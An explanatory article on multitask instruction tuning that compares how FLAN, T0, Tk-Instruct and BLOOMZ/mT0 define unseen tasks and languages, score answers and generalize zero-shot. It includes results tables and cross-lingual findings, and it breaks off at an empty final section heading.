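# Zero-shot generalization to new tasks and languages from multitask instruction tuning

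## What is multitask instruction tuning, and what counts as an unseen task or language?

Multitask instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow written instructions. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of raw text and train it further on many language tasks at once, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment classification, each phrased as an instruction with a correct answer. The aim is a model that can also follow instructions for tasks that were not included in this further training. Whether it can, and whether the ability extends to languages other than English, depends a good deal on what counts as "unseen", and the studies that established the method did not all define it the same way.

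### From raw text to instructions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns from hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens to predict the ones it cannot see. A decoder-only model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or the multilingual BLOOM, continues a text from left to right. An encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5 or its multilingual counterpart mT5, reads the input with one network and writes the output with another, and is pretrained to fill in gaps in text. Both kinds of pretraining produce a base model. Finetuning trains that model further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

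A base model can be good at continuing text without being good at following instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, to translate "The dog runs." into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". The usual remedy at the time was few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt to show the model what should come next. Zero-shot prompting gives only the instruction, and GPT-3 did much worse with it than with few-shot prompting on tasks such as reading comprehension and question answering. Wei and colleagues finetuned LaMDA-PT on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions and called the result FLAN.

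Three more projects used multitask instruction tuning. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, finetuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 into a model called T0. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks with detailed written definitions and used them to train Tk-Instruct and a multilingual version built on mT5. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, finetuned BLOOM and mT5 into BLOOMZ and mT0, mainly to study transfer between languages. The T0 and BLOOMZ papers use the terms multitask prompted training or finetuning for the same procedure.

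Each training example has an input *x*, made of the instruction and the text it applies to, and a target answer *y*. Finetuning adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the target becomes more probable given the input, one token at a time. The loss to minimise for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,w \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the target, $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before it, and $w$ is a weight. The sum runs over the target only. If the input is "Translate to English: Je t'aime." and the target is "I love you.", the model gets no credit for predicting the French or the instruction. With $w = 1$ this is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which is what Webson and colleagues used. Sutawika and colleagues set $w$ to one over the length of the target. Their targets ran from a single token to hundreds, and without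 the correction one long translation would have counted for as much as a great many yes-or-no answers.

Instruction tuning is "multitask" when trainers shuffle datasets for many tasks together. They cap the large datasets so that none dominates. Wei and colleagues, for example, took at most 30,000 examples from each. Finetuning uses much less data than pretraining. BLOOM was pretrained on about 350 billion tokens and finetuned on another 13 billion.

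### One test item in five formats

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. All four projects kept NLI out of training and used it as a test, so we can follow one NLI item through the different collections. The item comes from Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a dataset that asks only whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." The hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." The premise does not entail the hypothesis.

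In the raw dataset, this is a record with two text fields and a numerical label. A prompt template is a reusable text pattern with slots for the fields. It turns the record into text that a person could read and answer.

| Format | What the model reads | Target |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? OPTIONS: – yes – no | no |
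| P3 (used for T0) | If "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." is true, is it also true that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? | no |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task (answer 1 for entailment, 0 otherwise); a positive example (the Iraq pair, output 0, with a reason); a negative example (a pair about an oil refinery, with a wrong output and the reason it is wrong); then a new pair to complete | 0 |
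| xP3 | Suppose Todavía no se han encontrado armas de destrucción masiva en Irak. Can we infer that "Se han encontrado armas de destrucción masiva en Irak."? Yes, no, or maybe? | No |
| xP3mt | Supongamos Todavía no se han encontrado armas de destrucción masiva en Irak. ¿Podemos inferir que "Se han encontrado armas de destrucción masiva en Irak."? ¿Si, no o tal vez? | No |

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset. Up to three of these reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review is positive. The OPTIONS suffix lists the permitted answers, because the same answer could otherwise be worded as "no", "false" or "not entailed".

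Thirty-six contributors helped build P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, through an open call, and the collection reached 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Webson and colleagues define a prompt as an input template plus a target template, which maps the label to a word in a list of answers. Their example list for a three-way NLI dataset is "yes, maybe, no", and RTE uses only two of these words.

Task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 for FLAN's instructions, by Wang and colleagues' count. The answer can be an arbitrary code, such as 0 or 1, that only the definition explains. In this benchmark, the Iraq pair is the worked positive example, and the model has to answer about a different pair. By default, Tk-Instruct reads the definition and two positive examples, but not the negative examples or explanations. Its main scores are therefore not strictly zero-shot,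 although Wang and colleagues also trained and tested versions on the definition alone.

The last two rows illustrate how xP3 and xP3mt, the training collections behind BLOOMZ and mT0, differ in the language of their instructions. Neither collection contains an item like this, because NLI was a test task. The rows use the templates that Sutawika and colleagues used to test their models, and the Spanish sentences are illustrative because RTE is an English dataset. xP3 combines English instructions with data in 46 languages. For xP3mt, the team used Google's translation service to translate the instructions into the language of the data, except in datasets that already mix languages, where the instructions stayed in English. The target is "No" in both rows because the word is spelled the same in English and Spanish. For a true entailment, it would be "Yes" under xP3 and "Si" under xP3mt.

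The machine-translated prompts in xP3mt contain some errors. For example, one English template for paraphrase data labels its two sentences "Sent 1" and "Sent 2", and the Spanish version translates "Sent" as "Enviado", the past participle of "send". BLOOMZ-MT, the variant finetuned on xP3mt, still got better at human-written prompts in languages other than English, despite such errors in its training data.

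### When is a task unseen?

Under the loosest definition, a task is unseen if the test dataset was absent from training. A model could then be trained on one entailment dataset and tested on another, which would reveal little about how it handles new tasks. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule. They grouped their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and they count a dataset as unseen only if training included nothing from any cluster it belongs to. For example, they tested NLI on a model trained on everything except the NLI datasets, then put those back and removed translation to test translation. Each tested cluster therefore needs its own model, so "FLAN" refers to a family of models, and the published scores come from more than one of them.

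They also dropped the paraphrase datasets from training when testing NLI, and the NLI datasets when testing paraphrase. The two clusters are closely related, since a paraphrase is in effect an entailment that runs in both directions.

Webson and colleagues used one model and one fixed split. T0 is never trained on NLI, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion or word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word is intended). They held out NLI partly because people can do it without any training, and sentence completion because it might be too similar to NLI. They also did not train the main model on any dataset that GPT-3's developers had used to test GPT-3, which makes the comparison between the two fair. This single split tests transfer to only four kinds of task, three of which involve choosing between a few answers about a sentence or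 two. To supplement it, they tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual problems.

Sutawika and colleagues follow the same plan with three held-out tasks: NLI, coreference resolution and sentence completion. However, BLOOMZ and mT0 train on paraphrase data, and one of the training templates places the word "Question:" between the two sentences and ends with "True or False?". Sutawika and colleagues note that this pattern comes from GPT-3's prompt for an NLI dataset. One of their NLI test templates has the same structure and ends with "True, False, or Neither?". The models have not trained on NLI, but they have practised comparing two sentences with an almost identical prompt. FLAN's rule would disqualify this test. This does not make the BLOOMZ result wrong, but a gain on NLI is evidence of less generalization for BLOOMZ than the same gain would be for FLAN.

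Super-NaturalInstructions defines a task more narrowly, as a single mapping from input to output, so one dataset can yield several tasks. The NLI dataset MultiNLI alone supplies four of the test tasks. The 1,616 tasks, grouped into 76 types, are therefore not directly comparable to FLAN's 62 datasets. Super-NaturalInstructions reserves 12 types, containing 154 tasks, for testing, including textual entailment, title generation and grammar correction. It also removes from training any task built on the same source dataset as a test task, whatever its type. This guards against the possibility that a model might know the test passages from answering a different question about them, which the other schemes have no rule to prevent. These exclusions leave 757 training tasks for the English tests.

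All of these boundaries depend on judgement. Wei and colleagues concede that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective. Webson and colleagues call grouping by task an imperfect heuristic, and they group mostly by question format because the skills involved are hard to separate.

"Unseen" means unseen during finetuning, not necessarily during pretraining. Researchers can't guarantee that a base model saw no examples of a task in pretraining, because the web contains, for instance, whole pages of trivia questions with their answers. They can, however, search the pretraining text for the test items. Wei and colleagues found that nearly all items in two rounds of ANLI, an NLI dataset built from Wikipedia, overlapped with LaMDA-PT's pretraining text. But over 97% of those overlaps were in the background passages, not in the hypotheses that the model has to judge, so the answers had probably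 not leaked.

### When is a language unseen?

The data in a test item, the prompt around it, and the answer can be in different languages, so "the model works in Spanish" may describe any combination of the three. In the xP3 row above, the data are in Spanish, while the prompt and answer are in English. In XCOPA, a multilingual sentence-completion test, the candidate answers are sentences from the data, so a model given an English prompt about a Vietnamese premise still chooses between two Vietnamese sentences.

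Whether a language counts as unseen also depends on where in the model's training it appeared. There are four cases, and the same language can fall into different ones for different models.

| | In the instruction tuning | Absent from the instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **In the pretraining text** | Spanish for BLOOMZ | Spanish for BLOOMZ-P3, a variant finetuned on English only |
| **Absent from the pretraining text** | Twi for mT0 | Thai for BLOOMZ |

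The upper right cell, languages seen only in pretraining, is of most practical interest because raw text is much easier to find than labelled tasks. mT0 has at least 55 such languages, since mT5's pretraining data covers 101 and xP3 covers 46. The lower left cell, languages seen only in finetuning, is nearly untested. xP3 includes Twi only as translation data, and Sutawika and colleagues did not test mT0 on other tasks in the human languages in this cell.

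The lower right cell holds the languages that they call "never intentionally seen". They include "intentionally" because their search of BLOOM's pretraining corpus found small amounts of languages that nobody had meant to include. Thai made up 0.006% of the text they examined. If that share held across the whole corpus, about 20 million of the roughly 350 billion tokens BLOOM was trained on were Thai.

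Some "English-only" training included other languages. The version of P3 used for T0 and BLOOMZ-P3 is entirely in English, because Webson and colleagues excluded datasets in other languages and in programming languages. FLAN's instructions are also in English, but its training mixture included translation between English and eight other languages (French, German, Spanish, Romanian, Russian, Czech, Finnish and Turkish), except when translation was the task being tested. About 10% of the pretraining text for LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, was not in English either. A FLAN model's ability to handle a question in French is therefore weak evidence that English instructions alone produced that ability.

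Super-NaturalInstructions has a track for tasks in other languages, but it measures transfer to new tasks by models already trained on tasks in multiple languages. The track's training set has 1,271 tasks, and the benchmark contains only 1,040 English ones, so at least 231 of the training tasks must be in other languages. The clean test of transfer from English to other languages uses a multilingual base model finetuned on P3, such as BLOOMZ-P3 or its mT5 counterpart.

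### How do researchers score the answers?

T0 and BLOOMZ face most of their tests under rank classification. The model writes nothing. The evaluator computes how probable each permitted answer is, given the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p_\theta(c_t \mid x,\, c_{<t})$$

Here $C$ is the set of permitted answers, such as yes, no and maybe. Restricting the choice to $C$ avoids having to interpret other replies, but it can bias the scores. Webson and colleagues do not correct for answer length, so longer answers are at a disadvantage because each additional token can only lower the sum. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may spread probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving too little on the exact word in the list. Their OPTIONS suffix is meant to address this.

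Because the model always picks one of the permitted answers, random guessing scores about 50% on a two-way task and 33% on a three-way task. An accuracy of 45% is respectable on ANLI, which has three labels, but below chance on RTE, which has two. Untuned BLOOM scores close to chance on average, at least with untuned prompts and no worked examples.

Wang and colleagues let the model generate free-form text and compare it with reference answers using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. They consider this more realistic. It is also harsher, because a model that judges an entailment correctly but answers with a sentence instead of the expected "0" loses the point. ROUGE-L tracks accuracy well on classification tasks (a correlation of 0.97 across models and task types), but it is misleading on tasks like grammar correction, where copying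 the input earns a high score.

ROUGE-L has no strict chance level, but copying the answer of a randomly chosen worked example gives a rough floor. This baseline scores 28.5 on the English tests and 50.3 on the non-English ones. The non-English floor is probably so high because most of those tests are two-way questions about cause and effect. A score of 55 is therefore well above the floor in the English track but only slightly above it in the non-English track. Scores from either track cannot be compared with the accuracies reported for T0.

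The last choice is how to report results across prompts, since the same model can do well with one wording and badly with another. Webson and colleagues report the median and interquartile range over all the prompts for a dataset. Sutawika and colleagues pick five prompts at random and report the median. The FLAN paper reports both the mean over up to ten templates and the score of the template that did best on a small set of labelled development examples.

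The difference can be large. On CommitmentBank, a three-way NLI dataset, FLAN averages 64.1% over its templates and reaches 83.9% with the selected one. The test has only 56 items, so each changes the score by nearly two points. The best-known claim about FLAN, that it beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, is based on the selected templates. Choosing a template this way requires labelled examples of the task that is supposed to be new, which is why Webson and colleagues refused to do it. FLAN's averages are therefore a fairer guide to the results a user would get with one ordinary instruction.

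## How much did instruction tuning improve tasks left out of the training?

The instruction-tuned models FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct each did better on most held-out tasks than their base models, and usually better than GPT-3, which was larger than any of them. The gains tended to be large where the base model did poorly when given only an instruction, and they mostly disappeared on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence.

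These results date from 2021 and 2022, when GPT-3 was the obvious model to beat. Comparing each instruction-tuned model with its own base model is more informative than the often-quoted comparison with GPT-3. GPT-3 differs from these models in size and pretraining text, and from T0 and Tk-Instruct in architecture too, so a model could outperform it for reasons other than instruction tuning.

### FLAN: one model for each held-out cluster

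Google had pretrained LaMDA-PT on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. To turn it into FLAN, Wei and colleagues sampled from their datasets in proportion to size, but examples beyond the first 3,000 in a dataset did not increase its weight. They trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens in total, roughly one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. One run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

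FLAN received instructions, while LaMDA-PT received the prompts that GPT-3's developers had written, which read like text to continue, because an untuned model does poorly with instructions. The table gives a selection of the zero-shot results, with FLAN's scores averaged over its templates. The translation rows are in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. The other rows are percentages of correct answers.

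| Dataset | Task | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 2 | NLI, three possible answers | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| CommitmentBank | NLI, three possible answers | 42.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 |
| RTE | NLI, two possible answers | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions, four possible answers | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, answered from memory | 21.9 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
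| StoryCloze | Choosing the ending of a short story, two options | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| Winogrande | Working out what an ambiguous reference means, two options | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| WMT'14 | Translation, French to English | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| WMT'16 | Translation, English to Romanian | 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 |

Google's blog post *Introducing FLAN* (2021) reports that FLAN improved on zero-shot prompting in 21 of 25 tasks. Some gains were large, with French-to-English translation rising from 7.2 to 35.5 and OpenBookQA from 41.8% to 77.4%. Other tasks improved little or not at all. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0%, and FLAN averages 80.2%.

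A base model can fail a zero-shot test even when it has the skill, so the largest gains need careful interpretation. LaMDA-PT scores 7.2 on French-to-English translation with no examples and 34.7 with five, and FLAN's score with no examples is only slightly higher, at 35.5. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, LaMDA-PT rises from 51.0% to 92.3% with worked examples, and FLAN gets 92.6% without them. On these tasks, instruction tuning mostly had the same effect as providing examples, which is useful but different from teaching the model to translate.

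On ANLI, instruction tuning seems to have added something that worked examples did not. In the first round, five examples did not help LaMDA-PT (39.6% without them, 39.0% with them), while FLAN averages 47.7% with no examples. But on SNLI, a large three-way NLI dataset built from image captions, LaMDA-PT with worked examples reaches 54.7%, compared with 43.0% for zero-shot FLAN. How FLAN compares with a well-prompted base model therefore varies by task, even within NLI.

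The prompts given to LaMDA-PT may have suited it badly, since nobody had adjusted them for that model. Another experiment in the FLAN paper partly addresses this concern. In prompt tuning, researchers freeze the model, put a few trainable vectors (ten, in this case) in front of the input, and adjust those vectors on labelled data until the answers improve. Each model gets its own prompt, so the comparison no longer depends on how instructions are worded. Wei and colleagues did this for the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, each time using a FLAN model that had not trained on any task from the same cluster.

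With prompts learned from only 32 labelled examples, FLAN reached 83.0% on RTE and LaMDA-PT 52.4%. That margin is unreliable, since LaMDA-PT had scored 73.3% on RTE with an ordinary written prompt and its learned prompt must therefore have been poor. The runs on the full training sets are a better guide. FLAN led on all eight tasks, by 91.7% to 82.0% on RTE, 74.0% to 54.9% on a word-sense test, and smaller margins on most of the others. These tests are not zero-shot, but they suggest that finetuning changed more in the model than how it handles instructions.

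Leaked test items don't seem to explain the gains either. When Wei and colleagues removed every item that overlapped with the pretraining text, FLAN's accuracy with a single template barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.2% on RTE and from 74.6% to 74.8% on OpenBookQA.

FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with selected templates, and on at least 18 when its scores are averaged over templates. Those 18 are all six translation directions, all four closed-book question-answering datasets, three reading-comprehension datasets, four NLI datasets and StoryCloze. Choosing a template affects the size of some wins, such as the one on CommitmentBank, more than the number of wins. It adds only 0.1 points on the second round of ANLI and 1.2 on StoryCloze.

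The other counts in the paper use the selected templates too. With these templates, zero-shot FLAN beat GPT-3 given worked examples on 10 datasets. It also beat zero-shot GLaM, a Google model that activates only part of its network for each token, on 13 of the 19 datasets with published scores. In translation, though, GPT-3 given worked examples usually scored higher than FLAN.

### T0: a much smaller model with one fixed split

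Webson and colleagues started from a version of T5 less than a tenth the size of LaMDA-PT. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, which is unlike writing out answers, so they used a version trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-token prediction. They compared their results with this adapted T5 before any instruction tuning.

T0's training mixture had 39 datasets with about eight prompts each. Some datasets were a hundred times larger than others, so the team limited how often the biggest could appear. They treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had 500,000 divided by the number of its prompts. They saved several versions of the model during training and kept the one that did best on validation data from the training tasks, so no example from a held-out task influenced the choice. Because the team also refused to select prompts, T0's scores are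 about as close to strictly zero-shot as any in this literature.

T0 outperformed the untuned T5 on all 11 held-out datasets when both models were given the same prompts. This comparison isolates the effect of finetuning better than FLAN's main comparison, in which both the prompts and the training differed. One weakness is that the prompts were instructions, which a base model has not been trained to follow.

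Judged by its median score across prompts, T0 also matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets, although the largest GPT-3 has about 16 times as many parameters. The NLI results are the most striking, because the untuned T5 was behind GPT-3 on NLI, while T0 was ahead on every NLI dataset without having trained on the task. The comparison probably favors GPT-3, because its developers published a score for only one prompt per dataset. When Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with their own ten prompts, nine gave accuracy close to chance.

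The 14 BIG-bench tasks were less familiar. They included solving logic-grid puzzles, using clues to work out the order of objects in a row, and telling true statements from common misconceptions. The BIG-bench maintainers supplied the prompts. On these tasks, the team also tested two models that differed from T0 only in their training data. T0+ was trained on 49 datasets, including those that GPT-3's developers had used for evaluation. T0++ was trained on 55, adding the SuperGLUE datasets except the two for NLI.

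On 13 of the 14 tasks, at least one of T0, T0+ and T0++ beat all the baselines. The exception was StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps of reasoning. T0++ usually did better than T0+, and T0+ better than T0, which is relevant to how much the variety of training tasks matters.

The BIG-bench result of 13 out of 14 tasks is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Taking the best of three models gives the T0 family three chances at each task. The baselines were Google's own decoder-only models of various sizes, with preliminary scores, so they differed from T0 in more than instruction tuning. The 14 tasks were also a selection, mostly about language and with text that T5's vocabulary could represent. Still, the result counts against the idea that T0 had only learned to answer questions shaped like its training data, since logic-grid puzzles are not much like anything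 in the training mixture.

Webson and colleagues report that T0 did better than FLAN on CommitmentBank and RTE, about the same on StoryCloze and on COPA (a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect), and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. This is impressive for a model with a twelfth of FLAN's parameters. They add that T0++ beat FLAN on COPA and matched it on Winogrande, but those two results shouldn't count as generalization because only NLI and BIG-bench tasks were still held out of its training. T0++ also matched FLAN on ANLI, which does count because ANLI is an NLI task.

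### Why did finishing sentences not improve?

Both teams had trouble with the same sort of task. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of the seven commonsense and coreference datasets that Wei and colleagues tested, several of which consist of unfinished sentences or paragraphs.

Most of the losses were small. Averaged over its templates, FLAN lost 0.6 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four continuations of an everyday scene. It lost 1.0 points on Winogrande and 0.2 on WSC273, an older pronoun test with 273 items, where 0.2 points is about half an item. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on COPA to 12.7 on StoryCloze.

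FLAN had one serious loss elsewhere, on ReCoRD, which belongs to a group of tasks that mix reading comprehension with common sense. ReCoRD asks the model to fill a blank in a sentence about a news story. FLAN averaged 67.8%, compared with 87.6% for LaMDA-PT with one worked example and 90.2% for zero-shot GPT-3.

The FLAN paper argues that the instruction is redundant in these cases. A base model is pretrained to continue text, so when the task is to pick the likeliest continuation, the opening of the passage already shows the model what to do. On this account, instruction tuning helps the model understand which task a prompt describes, so it should help least when the task is clear without instructions.

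Webson and colleagues partly tested this by rerunning T0 without instructions on HellaSwag and Winogrande, the two datasets on which it had fallen short of GPT-3. They did so because T0's prompts for both had contained instructions, unlike FLAN's and GPT-3's.

| Dataset | Chance | T0 without instructions | FLAN, average template | What removing the instructions did to T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.93% | 56.4% | Raised the median from 33.65% |
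| Winogrande | 50% | 62.15% | 67.3% | No substantial difference |

On HellaSwag, the instruction was worse than redundant because it lowered T0's score. T0 scored less than nine points above chance with the instruction and matched FLAN without it. Perhaps the instruction made the passage look less like text to be continued, and so kept the model from using what it had learned in pretraining, but the rerun can't establish that. Even without the instruction, T0 scored below GPT-3, as did FLAN.

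The HellaSwag rerun is evidence that an instruction in the test prompt doesn't help with sentence completion, and it shows how a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability the model has. Whether instruction *tuning* helps is a separate question. Without instructions in the prompt, LaMDA-PT scored 57.0% and FLAN scored 56.4%, so finetuning made almost no difference here. Repeating that check for T0 would require the untuned T5's score on the same bare HellaSwag prompt.

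Winogrande fits this account less well. Although it looks like a completion task, T0 did about as badly without the instruction as with it. This may be just because the test is hard and T0 is small. LaMDA-PT, which has twelve times as many parameters, scored 68.3% without any instruction tuning.

StoryCloze also conflicts with the redundancy account, but in the opposite way. Picking the right ending for a story is about as close to continuing text as a test can be, so FLAN should have gained nothing. Instead, it gained more there than on any other commonsense dataset with a comparable base-model score. Some of the training tasks may have taught it to tell a sensible ending from a merely fluent one. A task's resemblance to pretraining therefore does not reliably predict where instruction tuning will fail to help. The redundancy account fits HellaSwag quite well, but the evidence does not support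 extending it much further.

### Tk-Instruct: more tasks and longer instructions

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of the three tests. They finetuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 tasks and tested it on up to 100 items from each of 119 other tasks in English. The test tasks included both writing and classification. Every system in the table received the task definition and two correctly worked examples before each item.

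| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 held-out English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a worked example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, finetuned on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Instruction tuning raised T5's ROUGE-L score by nearly 32 points. Without it, T5 did barely better than copying. A tuned T5 model also scored ten points higher than InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. This second gap is weaker evidence, because InstructGPT had learned from requests written by its users and contractors, not from academic datasets with expected answers of one or two words, and ROUGE-L rewards answers in the expected form. But InstructGPT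 may also have trained on some of the test tasks, which nobody outside OpenAI could check because its training data are private.

Wang and colleagues checked ROUGE-L against human judgment by showing crowdworkers the model's answer beside the reference answer and asking which they preferred, with ties allowed. The crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. Across the systems checked, these ratings had a correlation of 0.998 with ROUGE-L. This supports the ranking of the systems, but it is weaker evidence about any individual task.

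T0's score is surprising because the model had beaten GPT-3 on NLI, but here it scored two points above the untuned T5 and well below GPT-3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompt style caused the low score. T0 had trained on short requests without examples, while this benchmark gave it a long definition followed by two solved examples. The scoring was also different, since T0 had previously chosen among permitted answers and now had to write its own.

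If they are right, T0 had learned to handle new tasks only when the request looked roughly like those in its training. The same may then be true of Tk-Instruct, whose score of 62.0 comes from new tasks presented in a familiar layout of a definition, two examples and an item. None of the three projects' main results tests a model on a new task that is also phrased in a thoroughly new way. BIG-bench came closest, because other people wrote its prompts.

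Since 62.0 is not a zero-shot score, it matters how much the two worked examples contribute. Wang and colleagues trained smaller models, of 3 billion parameters, on different parts of the instructions. The following scores are for models that saw the same parts in training and testing:

| What the 3-billion-parameter model reads before the item | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A short label naming the dataset and type of task | 21.2 |
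| The definition only | 45.0 |
| Two worked examples only | 49.3 |
| The definition and two worked examples | 54.3 |

Adding the examples to the definition raises the score by about nine points, and the examples alone help more than the definition alone. A model trained on both but tested with only the definition scored 42.1, slightly less than a model trained without the examples. These results are for the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, so we can't subtract nine from 62.0 to get Tk-Instruct's zero-shot score. They do show that much of the generalization is zero-shot, because the smaller model, given only a definition, matched the 45.0 that GPT-3 scored with a definition and two examples.

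FLAN shows the same dependence. Adding worked examples at test time raised its average score on every task cluster Wei and colleagues tried, with the largest gains where the answer could take many forms. On WebNLG, where the model has to turn a list of facts into prose, its ROUGE-L rose from 43.4 to 58.8. The researchers suggest that the examples help the model work out what the output should look like, which a one-line instruction leaves vague.

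### How close did they come to supervised training?

The traditional alternative is to collect labelled examples of the task you care about and finetune on those. Wang and colleagues estimated how well that would do by finetuning an 11-billion-parameter T5 on up to 1,000 examples of each of the 119 test tasks. It scored 74.3, which they call an estimated upper bound, though it's only a bound for that model with that much data. The untuned T5 scored 30.2, so Tk-Instruct closed about 72% of the gap between the two without training on any of those tasks.

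For FLAN the distance varies enormously from one dataset to the next. These are its average-template scores beside those of an 11-billion-parameter T5 finetuned on each dataset:

| Dataset | Chance | FLAN, zero-shot | T5, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.0 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25.0 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50.0 | 80.2 | 91.2 |
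| RTE (NLI) | 50.0 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
| CommitmentBank (NLI) | 33.3 | 64.1 | 93.6 |
| MultiNLI (NLI) | 33.3 | 51.1 | 92.2 |

FLAN scores within five points of a model fine-tuned for the task on sentiment analysis, but on MultiNLI it closes less than a third of the gap between guessing and the supervised score. T5 reaches the supervised scores with a twelfth of FLAN's parameters, so anyone who had labeled data was still better off training on it.

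FLAN beat supervised models on a few tasks. It scored 66.5% on TriviaQA against T5's 60.5%, probably because the larger model's knowledge of facts matters more there than training on the task. Its leads on StoryCloze, HellaSwag and the third round of ANLI are less meaningful because they are over BERT-large, a far smaller model from 2018.

The gap on MultiNLI is surprising given how well FLAN does on RTE, since the two tasks are nearly the same. But RTE has two possible answers and MultiNLI has three. The third, "neutral", depends on where the annotators drew the line between a contradiction and a sentence that merely might be false, and a one-sentence instruction doesn't specify that line. Worked examples can help show where it is, and they raise FLAN from 51.1% to 60.8% on MultiNLI and from 43.0% to 62.3% on SNLI. Part of the gap may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the labelling convention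 more than an inability to compare two sentences. But even with the examples, FLAN is still about 30 points behind the supervised model on both datasets, and a misunderstood convention is unlikely to explain all of that.

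## Does training on English tasks improve the same abilities in other languages?

Training on English tasks improves the same abilities in other languages, but unevenly. When researchers finetuned the multilingual base model BLOOM on English tasks alone, it also got better at new tasks in other languages, and in Spanish it became almost as accurate as in English. It improved less in languages that were scarce in its pretraining text. On coreference resolution, one of the three held-out tasks, English training barely helped in other languages.

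### How the BLOOMZ and mT0 experiment worked

Muennighoff, Sutawika and colleagues finetuned two families of multilingual base models, BLOOM and mT5. The BLOOM models have 560 million to 176 billion parameters and were pretrained on ROOTS, a corpus of 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The mT5 models have 300 million to 13 billion parameters and were pretrained on 101 languages. Finetuning on the English-only P3 dataset produced BLOOMZ-P3 and mT0-P3, and finetuning on the multilingual xP3 dataset produced BLOOMZ and mT0.

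xP3 adds 30 multilingual datasets to P3, including kinds of task that P3 lacks, such as translation, text simplification and writing computer code. Its mix of languages follows that of ROOTS, though 39% of xP3 is English, compared with 30% of ROOTS. BLOOMZ therefore trained on both more languages and more tasks than BLOOMZ-P3. Comparing BLOOMZ-P3 with BLOOM isolates the effect of English training.

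Four datasets test the three held-out tasks in several languages.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Languages | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | NLI, three possible answers | 15 | 33.3% |
| XCOPA | Choose the more likely cause or effect (sentence completion) | 11 | 50% |
| XStoryCloze | Choose the ending of a short story (sentence completion) | 10, not counting English | 50% |
| XWinograd | Work out what a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution) | 6 | 50% |

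Each dataset has five randomly chosen English prompts that stay the same in every language, so a model tested in Chinese receives Chinese text inside an English prompt.

mT0 has no "before" score to compare with its results. Its base model had only learned to fill gaps in text, and the team judged it unsuitable for testing without finetuning. The evidence about English training alone therefore comes mainly from BLOOM.

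The choice of stopping point may have put BLOOMZ-P3 at a slight disadvantage. The team kept the saved version of BLOOMZ that did best on validation data, which for the largest model came after 2.09 billion tokens of finetuning. They then took BLOOMZ-P3 at the same step instead of looking for its own best stopping point.

### How much did English training help?

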